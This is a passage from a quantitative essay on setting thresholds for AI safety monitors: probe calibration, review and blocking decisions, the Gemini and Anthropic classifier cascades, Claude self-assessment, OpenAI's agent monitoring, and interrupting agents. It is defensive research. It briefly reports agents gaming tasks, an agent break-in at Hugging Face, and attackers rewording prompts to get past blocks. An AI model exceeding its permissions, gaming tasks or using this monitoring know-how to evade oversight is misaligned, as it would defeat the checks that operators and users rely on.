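A score of 0.5 has odds of 1. The prior odds are 36/64 = 0.5625 in training and 6/94 = 0.0638 in deployment. The corrected odds are 0.0638/0.5625 = 0.113, which gives a probability of 0.113/1.113, or about 10%. If one message in 1,000 were a hazard, the same score would give a probability of about 0.18%.

| Score learned at 36% | Probability at 6% | Probability at 0.1% |
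|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.18% |
| 0.90 | 51% | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 15% |

The invented score bands above contain only this kind of error. They describe a probe calibrated at a base rate of 36% and used where the rate is 6%.

For a linear probe, the correction only requires adding the logarithm of the ratio, here −2.18, to the bias. A clinic can instead leave the scores alone and adjust the threshold. If t is 5%, it should act on raw scores above 0.32. Elkan proved a theorem for making a similar adjustment before training by changing the proportion of negative examples (here, the harmless messages).

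The training base rate in the formula has to be the one the scores reflect. If the training procedure gave hazards and harmless messages equal total weight, that rate is 50%, whatever the actual mix in the training data. If someone later applied Platt scaling, the rate is the base rate of the cases used for scaling.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, states that the correction assumes each class looks the same in both populations and only the proportions may differ. This is true when researchers choose training cases by their label alone, as in a study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a biomarker has one distribution among sick people and another among healthy people, and both distributions are the same in two populations. The same reading means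 a 1.6% risk in the population where 1% of people have the disease and a 15.5% risk in the one where 10% do.

The triage data do not meet this assumption, because in training a physician's writing style was itself evidence of a hazard. That evidence is missing in a clinic where patients write all the messages, and changing the prior odds does not account for this. The corrected figure of 10% is a better starting point than 50%, but only labelled messages from the clinic can confirm it.

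Whether a probe's score is too high or too low can also depend on the base rate. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes of a conversation, compared with GPT-4o's labels, but half of their test cases were high-stakes. Suppose a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 60% chance of high stakes on such a balanced set. At a base rate of 4%, the same score would correspond to a chance of about 6%, so it would be much too high.

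### How a good ranking leads to bad decisions

Suppose a clinic intervenes when a patient's predicted risk exceeds 6%, and its model predicts twice each patient's true risk. Kerr and colleagues show that patients with predicted risks between 6% and 12% would receive an intervention they should not, because their true risks are between 3% and 6%. The calibrated version of a model always has an expected net benefit at least as high as that of a miscalibrated version.

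The table below gives the net benefit of acting on the invented messages at different score thresholds, in caught hazards per 1,000 messages.

| Act on scores of at least | t = 1% | t = 5% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every message) | 50.5 | 10.5 | −175.0 |
| 0.2 | 48.7 | 38.9 | −6.3 |
| 0.4 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.6 | 39.3 | 36.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.8 | 29.7 | 28.4 | 22.5 |

A clinic with a 20% probability threshold that treats raw probe scores as probabilities would act on every score of 0.2 or more. Its net benefit would be −6.3, which is worse than ignoring the probe, even though the probe's AUROC is 0.86. If the clinic acted only on scores of 0.6 or more, its net benefit would be equivalent to catching 22.5 hazards.

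Scores that are too low cause harm mainly when t is low. If t is 1% and a probe gives a score of 0.005 to messages that are hazards 2% of the time, the clinic fails to call patients it should call. Hoessly explains the harm from both overestimation and underestimation by the hazard rates on either side of the threshold. Overestimation brings low-risk cases into the flagged group, which can make acting on that group worse than doing nothing. Underestimation leaves high-risk cases in the unflagged group, which can make the policy worse than acting on everyone. Neither happens on average if each predicted risk matches the observed frequency, but calibration doesn't have to be perfect. A probe that gives 0.7 to messages with a 50% risk does no harm when t is 5%, because the clinic should act on them either way.

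### Choosing the score threshold directly

A clinic can avoid probabilities by labelling a representative set of messages, calculating net benefit at many score cut-offs, and using the best one. In the table, the best cut-off is 0.4 when t is 5%. With this method, the probe only has to rank messages well. Villuri and colleagues similarly fitted their new cut-off for a small model's answers. Setting the cut-off at the median margin, which needs no labels, worked about as well, but only because exactly half of their cases were valid. In a clinic where 6% of messages are hazards, a median cut-off would flag half of all patients.

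The best score threshold on a small sample may be best only by luck. When t is 5%, the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.6 caught hazards per 1,000 messages. If the band between them had contained six hazards instead of five, 0.2 would have been the better choice. The evaluator should measure net benefit on cases that were not used to choose the threshold. Even then, the threshold may perform differently on new cases. In one test in Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% gave false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% for two monitors. For one model Mishra and colleagues studied, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. Some of this variation is due to chance, because they chose each threshold on only 200 test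 cases.

Both routes need labelled cases, and both go wrong when the cases change. Choosing a score threshold is simpler if the clinic has one action and one value of t. If either changes, the clinic must recalculate the threshold, but it can reuse the same labels. Calibrated probabilities are more useful when the harm from a wrong decision varies from patient to patient, because each case can have its own t. They also let the clinic combine the probe with other evidence and adjust for a new base rate without starting again. If the only labelled set has a higher proportion of hazards than the clinic sees, either route still works if the clinic adjusts for its real base rate, provided hazardous and safe cases each look the same in the labelled set as in the clinic.

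### Calibration among reassuring answers

An override applies only to messages that the model has answered as if they were safe, so the probe's probability must be accurate for those messages. A probe that is calibrated over all messages can still overstate the risk in this subset.

Of the 50 invented messages with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, 10 (20%) are hazards. If the model's answers urge action on 7 of these hazards and on 5 of the 40 harmless messages, the other 38 answers are reassuring, and 3 of them (8%) are wrong. A clinic with a threshold of 10% should override none of these 38 answers, but it would override them all if it relied on the overall figure of 20%.

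The size of this error depends on how accurate the answers are. Qwen caught only 25% of hazards in the real messages and raised false alarms on about 10% of the harmless ones. At those rates, 17% of the reassuring answers in the same band would be wrong, which is close to the band's overall hazard rate of 20%. With a better model, a reassuring answer is stronger evidence of safety, so ignoring it leads to more needless overrides.

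The direct solution is to fit the Platt curve only on cases with reassuring answers. Alternatively, the clinic can fit it on all cases and add the model's answer as a second input. This uses the labels more efficiently, but in its simplest form it assumes the probe's score is equally informative whether or not the answer is reassuring. That may be false if the hazards a model misses are also harder for the probe to detect.

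Neither solution is possible with Basu and colleagues' real messages alone, because Qwen's reassuring answers missed only nine hazards. If about 5% of reassuring answers miss a hazard, as in those messages, a clinic would have to label about 2,000 reassuring answers to find 100 that miss one.

### Estimating a rare base rate

Once a monitor is running, it generates a steady supply of labels because a nurse reads every flagged message. These labels are a biased sample because they cover only flagged messages. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages with the same mix as in the score bands, and flags scores of 0.6 or more. The nurse reads 1,100 messages and finds 400 hazards. Treating those 1,100 messages as representative would put the base rate at 36%, which is too high. Dividing the 400 hazards by all 10,000 messages gives 4%, which is too low because it leaves out hazards in the unflagged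 messages.

To estimate how many hazards it missed, the clinic has to label a random sample of the messages it did not flag. If it reads 445 of the 8,900, or one in 20, it can expect to find about 10 hazards. Each represents 20 in the full set, so the estimate is 200 missed hazards, 600 in total, and a base rate of 6%. Because the sample contains only about 10 hazards, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 5% to 8%. The clinic can narrow that interval by sampling more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, as long as it weights each message by the inverse of its chance of selection. It can also use the labels, with the same weights, to refit the scores.

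Sampling requires a lot of reading when hazards are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged messages is a hazard, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no hazards.

It is also possible to estimate the base rate without new labels. If the true and false positive rates are known, the share of messages that raise an alarm determines it:

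base rate = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, an alarm rate of 12.8% implies a base rate of 4%. But when hazards are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can make this estimate far too high or too low. If the true base rate is 0.1% and the false positive rate is 11%, not 10%, the same calculation gives a base rate of 1.5%, about 15 times the true rate.

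Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating the base rate from the scores themselves. Their method starts with the training base rate, corrects every score with the formula for prior odds, and takes the average corrected probability as the new base rate, repeating these steps until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class. When the true base rate was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for the method based on error rates. Correcting the classifier with their method's estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. But 10% was the lowest rate they tested, and the method relies on scores that are well calibrated on the training population. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 messages, a clinic would do better to start from outside records,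 such as how often its patients need emergency care, and check that figure against a random sample.

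## Blocking, holding, or asking for a second opinion

A clinic with a suspicious message can trust the model's answer, overrule it, or hold it until a nurse has read the message. An operator worried about misuse has more options, such as logging the conversation, warning the user, passing the request to a weaker model or blocking it. Each option is best over a different range of probabilities. Pauker and Kassirer derived the limits of such ranges for doctors who can order a test before deciding whether to treat, and the same derivation gives the limits for a monitor.

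### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an operator can deliver an answer, block it, or hold it for a reviewer who is always right. As before, p is the probability of a hazard, L is the extra loss from a miss and B is the cost of a needless intervention, here a wrongful block. A review costs c, whatever it finds. The expected costs are

deliver: p × L

block: (1 − p) × B

review: c

Reviewing is cheaper than delivering when p is above c/L, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − c/B. It is therefore the best of the three when

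c/L < p < 1 − c/B

If L is 1,000, B is 10 and c is 0.5, this range runs from 0.05% to 95%. Without a reviewer, the operator would deliver everything below B/(B + L), or about 1%, and block everything above it.

| Probability of a hazard | Deliver | Review | Block | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | Deliver |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | Review |
| 1% | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Review |
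| 50% | 500.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | Review |
| 97% | 970.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Block |

The review reduces expected loss most at the old threshold of 1%, where delivering and blocking each have an expected loss of about 10. At 50%, where the probe is least sure, the reduction is only 4.5, because blocking is already a fairly good choice when a miss is so much worse than a wrongful block. If the review itself added a loss of more than 9.9, which is BL/(B + L), it would not be worth requesting for any output.

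### Reviewers who err, or take too long

Real reviewers make mistakes. Let q be the share of hazards that the reviewer catches and f the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly blocks. The expected cost of a review becomes

c + p × (1 − q) × L + (1 − p) × f × B

and comparing this with the other two costs gives new limits:

lower limit = (c + fB) / (qL + fB)

upper limit = [(1 − f)B − c] / [(1 − f)B + (1 − q)L]

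The table keeps L at 1,000 and B at 10.

| Reviewer | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, costs 0.5 | 0.05% | 95% |
| Always right, costs 5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Catches 99% of hazards, wrongly blocks 5% of harmless cases | 0.10% | 46% |
| Catches 90% of hazards, wrongly blocks 5% of harmless cases | 0.11% | 8.2% |
| Always right, but the delay costs 200 for each hazard | 0.06% | 4.5% |
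| Always right, but the delay costs 2 for each harmless case | 0.25% | 94% |

When reviewers miss some hazards, the lower limit of the risk range where review is worthwhile hardly changes, but the upper limit falls a lot. A reviewer who misses one hazard in ten is still useful for a message with a 1% risk. At a 20% risk, the operator should block without asking, because the reviewer would let a hazard through 2% of the time. The expected loss would be 20, compared with 8 for blocking.

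Delay has different effects in triage and in misuse cases. A patient with a swelling throat gets worse while her message waits for a nurse, so the clinic should hold only fairly low-risk messages and send the other patients to hospital at once. It can also reduce the danger by telling patients to call 911 if they get worse while they wait. In misuse cases, an attacker whose request is on hold does no harm, but legitimate users have to wait, so the operator should hold fewer low-risk requests.

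Nurses can also run out of time. Suppose the model has reassured all the patients in the calibration example, whose 1,000 messages fall into five score bands. Let L be 190 and B be 10, so t is 5%. Assume that a nurse's review is always correct and counts as a loss of 1.

| Score | Messages | Share of hazards | Best action without a nurse | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 720 | 1.3% | Let the answer stand | 1.4 |
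| 0.2 to 0.4 | 110 | 4.5% | Let the answer stand | 7.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60 | 10% | Send to hospital | 8.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 20% | Send to hospital | 7.0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 50% | Send to hospital | 4.0 |

Every review reduces the total loss, so with enough nurses the clinic should review all 1,000 messages. If it has time for only 220, the nurse should read those in the three middle score bands. The 60 patients with the highest scores go straight to hospital, and the 720 with the lowest receive the model's answers without review. The total loss is then 2,230, most of it from nine hazards in the lowest band.

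A nurse would more naturally start with the highest scores and work down. She would finish the top three bands but reach only 50 of the 110 messages in the next, for a total cost of about 2,450. The difference is slightly more than the cost of one missed emergency.

When the inbox is full, the real cost of each review rises from 1 to nearly 5, because it displaces another review that would have saved up to 4. At a cost of 5, the range in which a review is worthwhile shrinks from 0.5–90% to 2.6–50%.

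### Milder actions than blocking

Any action can go into the same comparison once it has two costs, one for harmless cases and one for hazards. Its expected cost is

(1 − p) × cost if harmless + p × cost if a hazard

The expected loss from each action is a straight line in p, and the operator should choose the action whose line is lowest at the current value of p. The losses below are invented and assume a service with no reviewers.

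| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if a hazard | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.02% |
| Deliver and log | 0.01 | 950 | 0.02% to 0.13% |
| Deliver with a warning | 0.2 | 800 | 0.13% to 0.26% |
| Answer with a weaker model | 2 | 100 | 0.26% to 7.4% |
| Block | 10 | 0 | above 7.4% |

A perfect, immediate review with a loss of 0.5 would make the warning and the weaker model unnecessary, because it would have a lower expected loss wherever either had been the best option. But chat users expect an answer within seconds. If waiting carries a loss of 2 for each harmless user, and the reviewer catches 90% of hazards and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, the weaker model is better than the review at every probability of a hazard.

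Anthropic chose to send flagged biology queries from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. A biologist whose query is rerouted still gets an answer, so each false alarm does less harm than a refusal, but that lower harm also justifies many more false alarms. Using the values in the table, an operator whose only alternative to delivering is blocking should block above 1%, while one whose only alternative is rerouting should reroute above 0.2%. A milder action can therefore affect so many more people that legitimate users as a group are no better off. The gain in safety also depends on the weaker model being much less useful to an attacker, which the operator has to test.

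### The Gemini cascade

The reviewer can be another language model. A cascade first runs a classifier that needs little compute, then runs one that needs more on only some cases. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, with a probe as the first stage and a second language model as the next. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. If the score is between the two, the second model reads the prompt and decides.

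Setting the thresholds at equal distances above and below the best single cut-off is simple but usually wrong, as the derivation above shows. In log-odds, the scale of a linear probe's raw output, the range from 0.05% to 95% extends 3.0 units below the 1% cut-off and 7.5 units above it.

Kramár and colleagues set the two thresholds separately. They sort a labelled set of prompts by probe score and start with the language model deciding all of them. Then they work inwards from both ends, reassigning prompts to the probe. At each step they choose the end where reassignment adds the least weighted error per language-model call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

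| Classifier | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Probe chosen for the cascade | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The probe and Flash together had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. If Flash had decided a random 8% of the prompts, the error would have been about 2.6%, so the improvement must come from which prompts Flash received. The improvement also requires the two to make different mistakes. For example, the probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.7%. Sending Flash more prompts than in the best setting made the results worse.

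The size of the benefit is uncertain. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best threshold look better than it is. They think this is not a problem because they varied only one parameter. The paper also gives two figures for the share of prompts that Flash decides, 8% in the main results and about 3% in an appendix. A fiftieth of the cost is 2%, so the 8% figure would fit only if those prompts were much shorter than average, which is possible because some test prompts were close to a million tokens long. With either figure the saving is large, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

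### Predicting whether a second opinion will help

McKenzie and colleagues' cascade collects a batch of inputs and escalates a fixed number to a second model, choosing those with probe scores closest to the middle of the batch. This assumes that a second opinion is most useful where the probe is least certain. But the second model may be wrong about the same inputs, and the probe may be confidently wrong about inputs that aren't escalated.

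Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a second probe to predict how much the larger model, which they call the expert, would improve the verdict. For a case with a known label, they define the value of delegating it as

v = probability the expert gives the correct label − probability the first probe gives it

A positive v means that replacing the probe's score with the expert's would bring the verdict closer to the truth. Because v depends on the label, it can't be calculated for a new case. The researchers calculate it for labelled examples and train the second probe to predict it from the same activations the first probe uses. In use, the system calls the expert whenever the predicted v is above a threshold, so it can make this decision as each case arrives.

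Two examples show the difference. The first probe correctly gave a low-stakes radiology report on a wrist a score of 0.05. The older method would have sent this report to the expert because 0.05 was near the middle of its batch, and the expert would have overturned the correct verdict, since it rated the report as almost certainly high-stakes. In the second example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly scored this as low-stakes, and the score was too far from the middle for the older method to escalate it. The new method kept the probe's verdict on the wrist report and sent the car question to the expert, which classified it correctly.

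The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. The operator sets a budget, such as sending at most 30% of cases to the expert, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 10%. The procedure then tests candidate thresholds on held-out cases, starting with the one that delegates least and stopping at the first that fails. A threshold passes if it delegates so few cases that the result would be unlikely if the true rate were above 30%. With about 555 held-out cases, as in the experiments, a passing threshold can delegate at most about 152, or 27%. The 3-point margin allows for chance. Across 500 random splits of the data, the method exceeded a 30% budget 3% to 4% of the time, well below the permitted 10%.

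Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets. With a strong expert, Gemma 3 27B, and a budget that allowed calls to it on 35% of cases, the new method beat the older one by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. With a weak expert, the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model that supplied the activations, the gains were 4.4 and 6.6 points. This expert was less accurate than the probe overall, so frequent calls to it made the results worse. Even when the budget allowed calls on 80% of cases, the new method called it on only about 35%.

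The operator can instead fix a minimum accuracy and minimise calls to the expert. The researchers required at least 80% accuracy and again allowed a 10% risk of missing that target. When they simply chose a threshold that reached 80% on the held-out cases, accuracy on new cases fell short in 43.6% of trials, compared with 5.6% when they used the statistical test. But the test found no acceptable threshold in a third of trials, and when it did find one, the system called the expert on 45% of cases, compared with 21% for the simpler procedure.

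An operator who considers one kind of error much worse than the other would need to change the method. The value v and accuracy both weight a correction from "safe" to "hazard" the same as the reverse, which implies a threshold probability of 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, the second probe should instead learn to predict the reduction in harm. Its predictions of v are also rough. Their rank correlation with the true value was only 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one.

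The budget holds on average for cases like those in the held-out set. At a target of 20%, the system sent the expert 32% of doctor-patient conversations but 8% of those about using software tools. A clinic that calibrated on the full mixture and then received only medical conversations would exceed its budget by more than half.

### How companies arrange the stages

OpenAI lists four automated layers in its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour by its own models: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows them. This order makes sense because an investigation, unlike a probe, is too expensive to run on everything. The cost c of each layer includes the expected cost of any later steps it triggers. If a model review costs 0.01 and passes a tenth of its cases to a person at a cost of 0.5 each, its expected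 cost is 0.06. With L at 1,000 and no errors, model review is then worthwhile for cases with a risk as low as 0.006%, compared with 0.05% if every flagged case went straight to a person.

Any layer that can dismiss cases might dismiss a real hazard. If each of four layers forwarded 95% of the hazards it received, people would see only 81% of all hazards. The early layers therefore need low score thresholds, even though this produces many false alarms for the later layers to remove.

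The number of cases people can read limits how many a monitor can send them. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system examined tens of millions of records of agents' work in about five months and escalated roughly 1,000 to human reviewers, or about seven a day. That is at most one record in 10,000. A single monitor with a false positive rate of 1% would have raised at least 100,000 false alarms on the same records.

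Later stages that read text can have the same difficulty. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which language models looked for misbehaviour in the logs of AI agents. One model, GPT-5, caught about 98% of the cases in which an agent had gamed its task. At scale, though, the auditors would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct ones, more than human reviewers could handle. An alarm with a 40% chance of being right is well worth reading by the standards above, so the problem is the number of alarms. An operator can add reviewers, or block the worst cases automatically and ignore the least serious.

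A thorough investigation costs far more than reading an alarm. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent about $400,000 using AI to read them, or roughly $300 per transcript if we ignore the message board. At that price, investigating a case with a 0.05% chance of being a hazard would make sense only if missing a hazard cost more than $600,000.

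OpenAI can stop agents that outside customers run on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the system flags it. Stopping the agent does not undo earlier actions, and developers generally cannot resume a stopped conversation. The guide tells them not to retry the work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what they had wanted. These limits raise the threshold for stopping an agent, because a late stop prevents only some of the harm, which makes L smaller, and a wrongful stop can throw away hours of legitimate work, which makes B larger. Making the agent wait for approval would prevent more harm but slow down every task. For models still in research, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another protection, running them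 in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit the damage an agent can do before anyone reacts.

The probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) can escalate an exchange but not refuse it, so it needs only one score threshold, unlike the probe in the Gemini cascade. This design makes sense if the second classifier is accurate and needs little computation, because the upper limit for sending an exchange to review is then close to 100%. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run its full classifier on every exchange.

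*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out other differences between the two companies' cascades. Anthropic's probe reads all the model's layers and examines both the request and the answer, while Google's reads one middle layer and examines only the request. Anthropic applied its system to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google applied its system to cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. The two systems' error rates are therefore not comparable.

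### Asking the model itself

A first stage can work without reading activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

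This takes much less computation than having a second model read the conversation, because the operator has already stored the results of processing the earlier text. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computation at under 2%. That is more than a probe needs, but far less than the roughly 25% that Cunningham and colleagues gave for a separate monitoring model.

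On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. A conversation counted as potentially harmful if a stronger classifier, a language model with detailed instructions, had flagged it. The 78% therefore measures agreement with another model, and some apparent false positives may be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

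Even so, if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, self-assessment would correctly flag 780 out of a million conversations and wrongly flag 9,990, so only 7% of its flags would be right. Reviewers can use the priority score to start with the most serious cases.

Judging by the results that 凤凰网 reports, self-assessment has two advantages over a probe. It works better in larger models. The smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, at the same false positive rate. It also extends to new kinds of harm. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. A probe learns whatever distinguishes the examples in its training set, so an operator has less reason to expect it to detect kinds of harm missing from that set.

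The method was much weaker at blocking attacks as they happened, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker learns which wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background. Every night the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team. In one case this revealed that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

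The calculations at the start of this section treat p as fixed whatever the operator does, so they leave out the possibility that blocking teaches attackers how to avoid the monitor. If it does, future hazards become harder to detect, and logging a case can be better than the table of actions suggests. However, logging lets the attacker get the answer. That may be tolerable for a scam that depends on thousands of requests, but not for a single answer that would help someone build a weapon.

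In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that the same model produces the answer and then reviews the conversation. A prompt that led it to help an attacker may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. A small separate classifier misses more of the context, but the attacker's prompt has not already misled it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's reasoning cannot override.

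A second monitor adds less when it misses the same attacks as the first. If a probe and self-assessment each missed 10% of attacks, 1% would escape both if their misses were unrelated, and 10% if their misses were identical. A probe is not fully independent of the model under attack, since it reads that model's activations. An operator can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same labelled attacks and counting how many of the probe's misses self-assessment catches.

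## Whether acting on a correct alarm helps

The fourth premise of the argument for overriding is that acting on a correct alarm helps. The calculations so far have mostly assumed this. To help the patient with swollen lips, a nurse has to read the alarm in time, reach her by phone and persuade her to go to hospital. If these steps work 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, only about half of correct alarms help anyone.

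### Recovery and disruption rates

An action can also spoil a case that would have gone well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects by running AI agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor that could interrupt them. The recovery rate r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention saves. The disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that it spoils. If an agent working alone fails on a share p of tasks, the intervention changes its success rate by

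change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > d / (r + d)

An action that saves 30% of failing tasks and spoils 10% of successful ones raises the overall success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 25% of the time.

The earlier threshold, B/(B + L), still applies, with B and L counted in successes. B is the disruption rate d, the average number of successes lost by acting on a sound case, and L is the recovery rate r, the average number gained by acting on a failing one. When the stakes are unequal, B becomes d times the harm of spoiling a sound case, and L becomes r times the loss from a miss. For the swollen lips, suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 19. The threshold is then 5% if the action always works. If it works half the time, a correct alarm prevents only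 9.5 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1/10.5, or 9.5%.

The rates that Vasudev and colleagues report cover all tasks, including those with no alarm, so they mix the monitor's accuracy with the effect of the action. An evaluator can separate the two by measuring r and d only on flagged cases. The rule stays the same, except that the share of alarms that are correct replaces p.

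### Interrupting agents

The monitor in this study was a critic, a small language model that read the agent's steps and predicted whether the task would fail. It did not use activations, but the question of what to do after an alarm is the same. On tasks excluded from its training, its AUROC was 0.94. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's context, up to three times per task. The researchers tried both actions with calibrated and uncalibrated scores, which gave four settings for each agent.

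They used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, 30 general assistant tasks from GAIA, and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld.

| Tasks | Agent | Success alone | Change, best setting | Change, worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 points | −7.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
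| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

No setting outperformed the unaided agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, nine of the twelve settings did better than the unaided agent and three did worse, but every difference was smaller than the 4 points the study could reliably detect.

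The most direct test of the fourth premise is to imagine a perfect critic that interrupts only tasks the agent would fail. With such a critic, undoing actions would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. The agents failed on 30% to 43% of these questions, so acting on a correct alarm would have prevented about 11% to 18% of the failures. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found an even smaller gain from asking models to revise their reasoning. When a perfect detector chose which answers to revise, accuracy rose by one point, perhaps because the model made the correction with the same flawed computation that had caused the error.

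False alarms caused most of their harm in an agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one example, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but an alarm led it to search instead of answering. The search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. Switching on the critic raised the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered from 3% to 46%.

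Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy mattered less than how well each agent handled interruptions. But the critic raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one Qwen run on HotPotQA, it interrupted 78 of the 100 tasks at least three times, although Qwen alone solved 58, so at least 36 of the tasks Qwen solved alone drew false alarms. Even with the best of six score thresholds, Qwen scored 3 points lower than it did unaided.

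In that run, the interruptions saved 7 tasks and spoiled 11. For HotPotQA and GAIA combined, the paper reports 58 tasks saved and 13 spoiled for GLM, 66 and 31 for Qwen, and 61 and 62 for MiniMax. These totals imply clear gains for GLM and Qwen, which contradicts the success rates in the table. The success rates are safer to rely on because the paper reports them for each run.

The evidence that the rule can predict results is also weaker than it first appears. If r and d come from the same runs as the change in success, the formula has to give the right answer. The only real forecast came from a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain, and success rose in all four settings of the full test. However, Qwen alone solved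 only about one pilot task in ten, so the estimate of d depended on very few successes.

Chance also affects both rates, because an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Choosing the better of two runs on every HotPotQA question would have raised Qwen's success from 57% to 68%. If neither run had a critic, about 11 questions in 100 succeeded only in the first run and about 11 only in the second, which would count as 11 recoveries and 11 disruptions without any intervention. The net change is still informative, but a pilot should repeat each task several times before anyone relies on r or d separately.

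### The same alarm with a better action

Acting on a correct alarm can help considerably when it preserves useful work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-reading monitor to stop coding agents that were likely to fail. After an alarm, the agent restarted, either from scratch or with its earlier code edits offered as an unverified suggestion that it could inspect, apply or ignore.

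Qwen3.6-27B attempted each of 100 software problems five times. At the loosest setting, the published percentages correspond to 194 alarms in 500 runs, of which 114 were correct and 80 were false.

| Action after an alarm | Failing runs saved | Sound runs spoiled | Correct alarms needed to break even | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
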